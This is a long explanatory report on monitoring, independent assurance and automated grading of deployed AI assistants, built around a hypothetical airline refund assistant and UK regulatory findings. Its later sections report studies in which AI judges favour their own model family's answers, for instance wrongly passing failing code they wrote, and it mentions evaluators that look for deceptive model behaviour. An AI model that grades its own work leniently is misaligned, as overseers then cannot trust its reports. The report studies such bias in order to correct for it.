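Anthropic plans to continuously test the quality of the systems that serve its customers, and has developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. The affected models kept the same names and versions throughout, so deployers depend on the company to do this testing well.

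Both accounts come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can't check figures such as the 0.8%. But the companies admit they ignored or misread warnings, and they had little reason to invent that admission.

### What a financial regulator found

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, looks at these problems across the industry in *AI in financial services* (2026). Published on 19 October, it collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision of firms, discussions with the industry, and projects in which firms test AI with the FCA's support. The FCA does not plan AI-specific rules. Its examples should help firms apply the existing rules, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The examples cover governance, accountability, operational resilience and the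 treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones.

The regulator found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the failings. The FCA also sees a risk that firms will rely too much on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), which makes gaps in monitoring more serious. A bank that left all monitoring to its provider would have waited about a month for Anthropic's routing fault to be fixed, perhaps without knowing that anything was wrong.

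Some of the good examples come from AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms work with the regulator, the FCA, on applications that are ready for use. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* names NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first group, and includes live monitoring among the questions the scheme helps firms address. Firms that volunteer for the scheme are probably more careful than average.

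The industry had reason to expect this. Six months earlier, WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a law firm's guide, had described the FCA's view that firms should understand drift and monitor their models continuously. Lawyers now expect the regulator to become stricter. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 firms. Financial firms may also have legal duties to monitor that an airline does not have.

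### Privacy, cost and late discovery

The refund assistant's traces contain names and booking numbers, and sometimes details of an illness or a death. Customers may not expect anyone to read them. But privacy rules can slow the search for faults, as they did at Anthropic by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Removing names isn't always enough, because research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues found that timestamps and details of activity could help an outsider identify a user. Software can instead summarise patterns across many conversations, but the summaries lose detail that a reviewer might need. The airline's task is easier than Anthropic's, because its refund staff already handle customers' bookings. It can have them review the traces, then delete the traces after a fixed period.

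The expense of monitoring is a harder problem to solve. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing 200 conversations a day takes ten hours of staff time, and reviewing all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours. Experts at the NIST workshops said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of the expense, and that qualified people are hard to hire. The airline could cut the sample to 50 conversations a day, but it would then need 23 days of reviews, instead of six, both before and after a change to confirm that its failure rate had doubled.

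The most serious objection is that monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to someone. This may be acceptable for a refund that is €30 too low, because the airline can find the customer in the traces and pay the difference. But the airline can't take back a passenger's travel plans once the assistant has disclosed them to someone else. Staged release puts fewer people at risk, but it may not reveal a rare failure before everyone has the new version. At 400 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about once every 25 days, and the airline would probably have completed the release by then.

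## The view that testing should be independent, and who offers it

The airline employs the refund staff who review the assistant's conversations, the engineers who write its test cases, and the managers who decide when to launch. Advocates of independent testing consider this a problem whichever methods the airline uses. They want someone with no stake in the launch to run the tests, or at least check them.

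The problem gets worse if the airline has bought the assistant. When a vendor says that its product answers 97% of refund questions correctly, the airline would want to know which questions the vendor asked, who decided the right answers, and how many earlier runs the vendor left out. The vendor could have reached that figure without lying if its engineers wrote some tidy questions, fixed the failures, and then tested the product on the same questions again. The airline could find this out from the vendor's test set and records, but the vendor may treat both as trade secrets.

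The airline could run its own tests if it had staff who could draw a sample, label cases and calculate a margin of error. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), recommends outside firms partly because many organisations lack these skills. It adds that the public cares as much about who did the checking as about how they did it.

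Advocates disagree about how independent the tester must be. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) allows anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would include the airline's own internal auditors. The Singapore pilot required a separate organisation. Internal auditors are cheaper and already know the business, but they have the same employer as the project team, so a regulator or customer would probably trust their findings less.

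### What financial firms know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is its fourth survey with the FCA of UK financial firms about AI. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. The share was higher among systems that firms classed as highly material, where it rose from 35% to 53%.

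Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on the survey. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents cited limited transparency as a constraint on using third-party AI. It also reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

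It's hard to tell whether understanding has improved. In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. But that figure covers all their AI, including systems they built themselves. The regulators also warn against comparing the surveys directly, because the respondents and scope have changed.

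The firms assessed themselves and had some incentive to look competent, so even 24% may be too high. The survey is good evidence that buyers aren't checking much, but it doesn't show that the suppliers' assurances were wrong or that firms relying on them had more failures.

In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, written for the trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) says that most operators of essential services such as energy and water also buy AI rather than build it. She therefore treats the purchase as a chance to ask for evidence, and argues that reusable evidence would spare buyers and suppliers from repeating the same work. For instance, ten airlines that bought the same assistant could share one test of its booking tool. Each airline would still have to test the assistant's answers itself, because each has its own refund policy.

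### What a client can get

Providers of independent testing sell or publish quite different things, sometimes under the same name, "AI assurance". It helps to sort them by what the client receives.

| What the client receives | Examples of providers | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Test report on a model | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research | A developer's model, often before release |
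| Test report on an application | PRISM Eval, Guardrails AI, SoftServe | The model together with its instructions, documents, tools and filters |
| Audit opinion | Accountancy firms | Whether the evidence supports a claim about a system or how an organisation runs it |
| Certificate | BSI and other certification bodies | Usually the organisation's procedures |
| Software | Credo AI, the Institute's free tool Inspect | Whatever the client decides to test or record |

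The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the most advanced models, mainly for security risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and count similar bodies in ten other countries. METR, a non-profit in California that also tests models, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Apollo Research, a firm in the UK, looks for deceptive behaviour in models.

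The airline might use what these organisations publish to choose a model, but it can't learn from them whether its refund assistant deducts the right fee, because none of them has seen the airline's policy pages. To find that out, it needs a specialist firm that tests applications, like those in the Singapore pilot. These firms work for the deployer or vendor, and the client usually decides who sees the report.

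Accountancy firms come from a profession in which outsiders check a company's claims. Suppose the airline states that fewer than 1% of its refund rulings are wrong. An accountant could check how staff drew the sample, have an expert rule again on some of the cases, and give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the claim. The airline would do most of the testing, and the accountant would make it harder to manipulate the results. But accountancy firms also run technical tests, as PwC did for a bank in the Singapore pilot. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, ICAEW, the accountants' professional body in England and Wales, welcomes the UK roadmap's focus on independence, competence and ethics, which are also principles of its own code.

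Software is the least independent of these options because the client runs it. Credo AI's tools support a company's internal governance, and Inspect is an open-source framework for running evaluations. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, so an outside tester could rerun an airline's Inspect evaluation without rebuilding it. But if the airline chose easy questions, the outside tester would get the same misleadingly high score.

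### Certifying an organisation and testing a product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system here means the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor from a certification body checks, for example, who is responsible for the refund assistant, how the airline assesses its risks, and what staff do after a complaint. If the arrangements meet the standard, the airline gets a certificate.

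That certificate gives no error rate. If the assistant were again using the outdated policy page with the €80 fee, the certification auditor might ask how the airline keeps its policy pages current, learn that a named manager reviews them every quarter, and be satisfied. A tester who asked the assistant a few dozen refund questions would almost certainly find the wrong fee.

A product test has the opposite weakness, because it describes only one version of the assistant and the result may not hold after the developer updates the model. An airline with a good management system would have a rule for retesting after such updates and someone responsible for enforcing it. The two kinds of check complement each other, but a buyer needs to know which one it is getting. If a vendor advertises itself as certified, the airline should ask what the certificate covers, because it might cover how the vendor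 develops its products but not the company that supplies the underlying model.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, offers an Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which DSIT describes as independent verification that an AI system performs as intended. BSI examines the system's algorithms, models and data, and uses the ISO/IEC 24027 standard to measure bias consistently.

Someone also has to check the certification bodies, and in the UK that is the job of UKAS, the national accreditation service. When DSIT published its roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A customer who relies on a certificate from an accredited body is relying on UKAS having checked the certifier and the certifier having checked the airline, and both checks can be done without asking the assistant a question.

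Standards for testing are less mature. DSIT lists existing standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and cybersecurity, but says that many are new and few organisations have adopted them. The standards also leave important choices open, so two testers can measure bias the same way and still disagree about how much is acceptable. For generative applications, testers mostly depend on voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's starter kit and NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations.

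A year later, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still found assurance claims hard to verify or compare because providers lack common benchmarks and metrics. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in metrology (the science of measurement), has opened a Centre for AI Measurement to work on this. Two firms that measure the same assistant's error rate should agree to within their stated errors, as two laboratories weighing the same object should. At present the firms could easily disagree, because they would write different questions and grade the answers differently.

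### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government wants independent AI assurance to become an industry. DSIT's roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the UK market, which employ an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy (gross value added) in 2024. But the roadmap estimates that only 161 assurance firms are UK-based, and it describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market, so the airline has fewer than 524 independent testers to choose from.

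DSIT thinks the market could grow by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly nineteen times its 2024 size, if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. At the launch of a government consortium in 2026, techUK's Sue Daley spoke of six-fold growth over the next decade. The two forecasts differ too widely to be much help to a firm deciding how many testers to train.

The roadmap treats the quality of these services as the main problem. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but it's hard to tell how good they are, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. DSIT compared three remedies:

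| Remedy | Who or what gets the mark | What the airline would learn | DSIT's main reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | The tester has relevant skills | It depends on training and qualifications that are still missing |
| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | The tester uses a recognised method | It is slow and costly, and experts don't yet agree on the best methods |
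| Accreditation | A firm | An official body has checked that the firm is competent and impartial | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

DSIT preferred to start by certifying or registering individual practitioners. Professional certification usually follows a course of study, while registration recognises the skills and experience a person already has. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for people in cybersecurity and its specialisms. DSIT thought AI auditors might be the first group covered, since auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

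Certifying procedures looked less promising partly because of experience in cybersecurity. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't seek it because of the cost. A certified procedure is also hard to change. If a testing firm got approval for a fixed set of hostile prompts, it might still be using them a year later, after attackers had changed their methods.

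DSIT's choice seems reasonable for a young market, but a qualified tester can still use a poor method, have too little information or work for a client who wants a particular answer. The roadmap also excludes certification of AI products, so customers could not learn from any of the three remedies whether a particular assistant works. Singapore, by contrast, already has accredited testing firms.

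It is also unclear what a qualified tester needs to know. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of AI. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

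The government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 to work on these problems. BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the founding members, which include BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. techUK runs an advisory group for companies that build, buy and deploy AI, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026).

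The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should deliver in that time:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it;
- a statement of what information testers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting the UK's approach to those of other countries;
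- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

In September 2026, techUK described the code, the skills framework and the work on information as under way. At the end of November, Buckley still described the consortium's work on the profession as in progress. The government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund seems to be running late. DSIT had promised to open the first round in spring 2026, but techUK still planned to discuss at its September meeting what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

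### A framework for outside assessors

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have drafted a procedure that outside assessors could follow. They borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and an assurance engagement also examines how the company produced them. Their assessor likewise examines both the AI system and the work that went into it. Ideally, the assessor returns after each stage of the project to recommend improvements.

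The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users, and members of the communities the system affects.
2. Interview them about every stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Rate the process and the outcome separately on each topic, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
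4. Combine the ratings into a grade for the whole system, and write a report with recommendations.

One topic is whether the system fits how the organisation works. The researchers would rate the airline's process as lagging if the project team had never considered how refund staff handle requests today, and the outcome as lagging if the old way of working were better in every relevant respect. They rate the two separately because a careful team can still build an assistant that nobody needs, and a careless team can build a useful one by luck.

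There are four overall grades. The highest is for systems that meet best practice, the second is for those that meet only basic expectations, and the third is for those that don't meet even these. The lowest is for cases where the assessor didn't get enough access to judge, so an organisation that withheld its records would get a poor grade instead of no grade.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. They interviewed four people who had worked on it, and used this case to develop the rating scheme and revise the interview questions before starting the second. The second system was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and it was still in testing. For this case they interviewed seven people, including three end users.

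The interviews revealed problems that a test of the outputs would have missed. A leader on the document project said the business had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left both teams with gaps in their knowledge of earlier decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one outside assessment, it should probably have it while it is still deciding whether to build the system.

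But the trials left out half of the method. The researchers didn't collect the data, performance results or documents they would have needed to judge outcomes. On their own scale, an assessor without that evidence might have to give the lowest grade. They also didn't interview anyone from the communities affected, or follow either project to see whether the recommendations helped.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also assessed the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable, but they hadn't used it. One thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Others suggested changes for companies that build on someone else's model, such as a separate role for the people who integrate it. The airline would need such changes. NIST and a centre at the university helped fund the work. PwC, which sells assurance services,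 sponsors the centre.

The trials therefore support the claim that structured interviews by outsiders can reveal bad decisions about a project, but they don't show that systems with higher grades work better.

### Access, fees and unproven methods

Sceptics doubt that outsiders can get the information they need. DSIT's list of what an assessor may need includes the system's requirements, training data, algorithm and parameters, and records of monitoring and repairs. Companies may refuse to share it because they fear losing trade secrets or exposing security weaknesses, and some haven't kept the records.

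How much this matters depends on the job. A tester can estimate the refund assistant's error rate through the chat window by asking real questions and comparing the replies with answers agreed by refund experts. Finding the cause of an error takes more access, as AIDX discovered in Singapore when it couldn't tell whether a filter or the model had produced a blank analysis. The airline can give the tester its own instructions, documents and traces. If it buys the assistant, it should get the vendor to agree to outside testing before signing the contract, while it can still choose another product.

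Testing the underlying model is harder to arrange. Even the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The Institute regained access after 17 days. *Secure enclaves* can overcome some of the companies' concerns about confidentiality. These are protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model while both sides keep their material private, and the Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried them out. The company or its government can still refuse to allow the test.

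A testing firm has a reason to be lenient if the airline chooses it, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Defenders of the arrangement can point out that companies also pay their financial auditors, who work under professional codes and can lose their licences. AI testers in the UK don't yet have an equivalent. The consortium's code will be voluntary, though with a public register, testers would at least risk losing their place on it.

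Honest testers can produce a misleading result too, if the client decides which reports to show. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers 2% of the time, and the airline's release gate allows at most three errors in 300 randomly chosen questions. The assistant has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the airline hires three firms and each draws its own 300 questions, the chance that at least one reports a pass is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. The airline could then publish that report and withhold the others. A regulator or business customer can guard against this by asking for every report the airline commissioned, including those from firms it dismissed.

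Many companies would rather not have outsiders assess their systems. One expert Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Other experts thought companies might be more willing if the procedure suited their industry. According to techUK, demand for assurance is growing because investors, insurers and purchasing departments now ask for evidence. But techUK has an interest in saying so, since it represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance services.

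Companies that agree to independent testing may only want a document to show people. Kim and colleagues worry about such performative compliance, and suggest that researchers study whether regularly publishing assurance reports would pressure companies to improve. A scheme that required publication might get fewer volunteers than Singapore's confidential pilot, but customers would learn more from it.

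Even published reports are hard to use because there are no agreed tests. One firm might score the assistant at 96% for faithfulness and another at 91% only because they define faithfulness differently. Until there are agreed standards, firms should define each measure in their reports and explain how they chose the test questions. The airline can also keep the raw results so that the next firm can score the same answers by its own method.

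The tools may be poor. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Earlier research by some of the Carnegie Mellon team found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Both figures cover a wide range of tools, including checklists and questionnaires, so they aren't failure rates for the firms that test applications, but they are a good reason to ask a testing firm for evidence that its methods find faults.

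The airline could get some of this evidence itself by planting errors, as Xiong and colleagues did in code. It would set up a private copy of the assistant and add ten known faults, such as the outdated page with the €80 fee, a missing rule for infants, and a booking tool that returns another invented customer's record. The testing firm would examine the copy without knowing the changes. If it found nine of the ten faults, the airline would have some reason to trust the firm's report on the real assistant. If it found only three, the airline should look for another firm before relying on a report that finds no faults.

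## Whether a model can grade another model's answers

At three minutes per answer, the airline's refund staff would need 50 hours to grade the 1,000 cases in a release gate, and another 50 for every new version. A team that wants to check more than a small sample needs an automated grader. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, the grader is usually a model judge, which is why most teams in the Singapore pilot used one.

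Supporters consider a model good enough to grade answers if it agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other. Sceptics object that the airline would be checking one fallible model with another, and that both might make the same mistakes. Other automated graders can also make mistakes, but of different kinds.

### What each kind of grader can find

| Grader | What it can detect in a refund answer | What it tends to miss | Cost |
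|---|---|---|---|
| Refund staff | Nearly any fault, including missing advice | Faults that staff overlook when tired or disagree about | About three minutes of staff time per conversation |
| Rules in code | Wrong amounts in fixed fields, dead links, forbidden phrases | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Engineering time at the start, then almost nothing |
| Text-similarity score | Wording far from a reference answer | Small differences that matter, such as a wrong number | Almost nothing to run, but staff must write the reference answers |
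| Small classifier | The one fault engineers trained it to find, such as toxic language | Everything else | Labelled examples for training, then very little |
| Model judge | Most faults that a written instruction can describe | Omissions, and errors that look plausible | A model fee per answer, plus expert labels for calibration |

A common similarity score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is "You will get €250 back". The wrong answer "You will get €220 back" scores 0.8, because four of its five words match, while the correct answer "The refund is €250" scores only 0.22. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that counted an answer as correct above 0.3 and others that required 0.5. Both cut-offs would accept the wrong answer here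 and reject the correct one.

### Defining a faithful answer

A model judge can handle both wordings, but it needs a definition of the fault. Suppose the policy page says only that the airline deducts €50 from a flexible ticket cancelled in time, and the customer paid €300. Three common definitions of a faithful answer give different verdicts:

| Answer | The page supports it | The page doesn't contradict it | The page doesn't contradict it, and it is true |
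|---|---|---|---|
| "You get €250 back." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "You get €250 back on the card you paid with." (true, but not on the page) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "You get €250 back within five days." (false, but the page doesn't mention timing) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "You get €220 back." | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Even the €250 is only implicit, because the reader has to calculate it from the fee. For such cases, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates statements that a source supports explicitly from those it supports implicitly. It also separates contradictions from fabrications. These labels would have helped the testers in Singapore who struggled to tell useful inference from invention.

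Valjakka and colleagues measured what happens when the judge and the experts define a wrong answer differently. They collected 900 answers from three small models, and a person marked each one as wrong only if it contained a contradiction or a false claim. Seven judges then graded the answers. When the instructions told a judge to fail anything that the reference answer didn't support, most of its mistakes were false alarms about correct answers with extra detail. Changing the instructions to match the person's definition improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model. More capable judges didn't reliably raise fewer false alarms.

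The airline probably wants the strict definition, since it doesn't want the assistant to promise anything outside the policy. But its staff have to label answers by the same definition, or the team will mistake a difference in definitions for errors by the judge.

### Building and calibrating a judge

The team first writes the criterion as a question, such as "Do the policy passages support every amount, deadline and condition in the reply?" In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, a co-founder of the evaluation firm Ragas advises teams to pick one to three qualities per answer and to use pass or fail where the boundary is clear.

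The criterion then goes into the judge's instructions. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives example instructions for grading summaries. The judge receives the source document and one sentence of the summary, and returns 1 if the document supports every factual claim in the sentence and 0 otherwise. It must also return 0 when in doubt, which probably catches more unsupported sentences but also causes more false alarms.

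Next, two members of the refund staff label a sample of real answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and write down a reason for each failure. The team reads the cases where the staff's labels differ from the judge's verdicts and revises the criterion or the instructions. It should then measure agreement on labelled answers it hasn't used for revisions, because the revisions may fit only the answers they were based on.

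The share of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement when most answers are good. Suppose staff label 1,000 answers and find 40 bad ones. The judge flags 32 of these, and also flags 48 of the 960 good answers. Its verdict matches the staff's in 94.4% of cases, but a judge that passed everything would match in 96%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

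Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The judge that flags 80 answers has a kappa of about 0.51, and the one that passes everything has 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges for *Reliability without Validity*. On one benchmark, verdicts that matched human labels 79–85% of the time had kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their matching rate leaves out cases that people had labelled as ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

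If better instructions aren't enough, the team can train the judge on expert labels. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model on 2 to 46 physician-graded cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks. Putting graded examples in the instructions helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on another from 76% to 67%. The trained judge runs on a single graphics processor, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient data to an outside company.

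### Agreement with experts

Several studies measured how well a judge agrees with experts and how well experts agree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 yes-or-no judgments about clinical answers. *PRBench* (2025) had judges and pairs of experts grade answers to 101 professional tasks. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a junior colleague graded 640 answers to questions about eye health.

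| Study | Quality graded | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Meets set criteria | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| *PRBench* (judge: GPT-4.1) | Meets set criteria | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *InsightPro* (judge: GPT-6 Astra) | Average of six qualities | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Accuracy | 0.79 (senior doctor) | 0.66 |
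| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Completeness | 0.44 (senior doctor) | 0.57 |

The figures are kappas, except those from *InsightPro*, which are correlations. On everything but completeness, the judge agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't make it a better grader. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that averaging several experts removes some of their individual quirks, so a judge can agree with the average more closely than one expert agrees with another. *PRBench* avoids this problem by comparing each judge with one expert at a time, and its judges still did as well as the experts, except for a weaker model, whose kappa was 0.54.

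Buckley and colleagues found less favourable results when they compared model judges with 9,217 physician scores. The best of three leading models matched the physicians' agreement with each other on three of five tasks. On the other two, its agreement with physicians was 87% against their 92%, and 84% against their 95%. The best model also differed by task, so a team can't choose a judge by its results on a different task. On one 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of responses, but Claude and GPT-5 on only 28–30%.

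Experts often disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 grading items, with a kappa of 0.51. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in about 22.5% of cases on a medical benchmark, which limits how closely any grader can agree with them. Agreement also depends on the quality being graded. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view.

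Cheaper human labels can be worse than a model judge's. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two model judges agreed with experts much better than crowd workers did on three of four qualities of a summary. The airline should use people who decide refunds for a living to label its sample, even if that means it can afford fewer labels.

### Facts that a summary leaves out

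The low figure for completeness fits a wider weakness in grading omissions. A colonoscopy summary that contains 19 of 20 equally weighted facts scores 95% even if the missing fact is the number of polyps. The team can fix the weighting by making each decisive fact a separate pass-or-fail criterion, but the judge still has to detect when one is missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the fact was added or altered, but in only 50–63% when it was missing, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes didn't solve the problem. The researchers think judges miss omissions because there is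 no text to check, as there is with an invented claim.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even the most sensitive version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them and 6.2% of the sound notes. This gap is serious because omissions made up 54–86% of the errors in AI-drafted clinical notes in the audits that Fox and colleagues cite. In another study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

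People don't always agree on which omissions matter, though. Of the 250 possible omissions that two clinicians reviewed for *OmitEHR* (2026), 141 seemed meaningful to at least one of them, but only 71 to both. The airline may find it easier to list what each kind of reply must mention, such as the deadline for claiming, and check for each item.

### Order, length and family

When a model compares two answers, their order can decide which one it prefers. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the order hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the small model Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be unreliable.

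In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four older open models reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers changed places, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

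The evidence on whether an answer's length affects the verdict is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link in any of their 21 judges, but they used a single set of instructions and warn against generalising from their study. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models preferred padded answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones. The airline can test its own judge by adding empty sentences to answers that staff have already graded and checking whether the verdicts change.

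Sceptics mainly worry that a model acting as judge will be lenient towards its own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. To control for quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names made little difference, so the cause is probably something in the text, such as its style. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, as text from other families.

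But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed little bias either way. The grading method may explain part of the conflict. Buckley and colleagues had judges score answers against a rubric, whereas Ansari and colleagues had them rank competing answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared answers directly than when they graded them against criteria.

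Clear criteria don't entirely stop models from favoring their own answers. Pombal and colleagues had AI judges predict whether program code would pass tests that a computer could run. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code that it had written as failing code from an unrelated model. But such mistakes were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On a medical benchmark, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

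### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the airline knows how often its judge is wrong, it can allow for the errors. Suppose the judge flags 8% of all answers. The labelled sample shows that it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If *f* is the true failure rate, then

0.08 = 0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

*f* = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

Of 20,000 answers a day, 800 are bad, a true failure rate of 4%. The judge flags 640 of these and misses 160. It also flags 960 good answers, so it flags 8% of all answers, twice the true rate.

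Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If staff measure those rates on 200 randomly chosen answers, this method gives a corrected failure rate of 4%, plus or minus about 4.2 percentage points, even if the judge grades all 20,000 conversations. If the airline used only the staff's 200 labels, the margin would be about 2.7 points.

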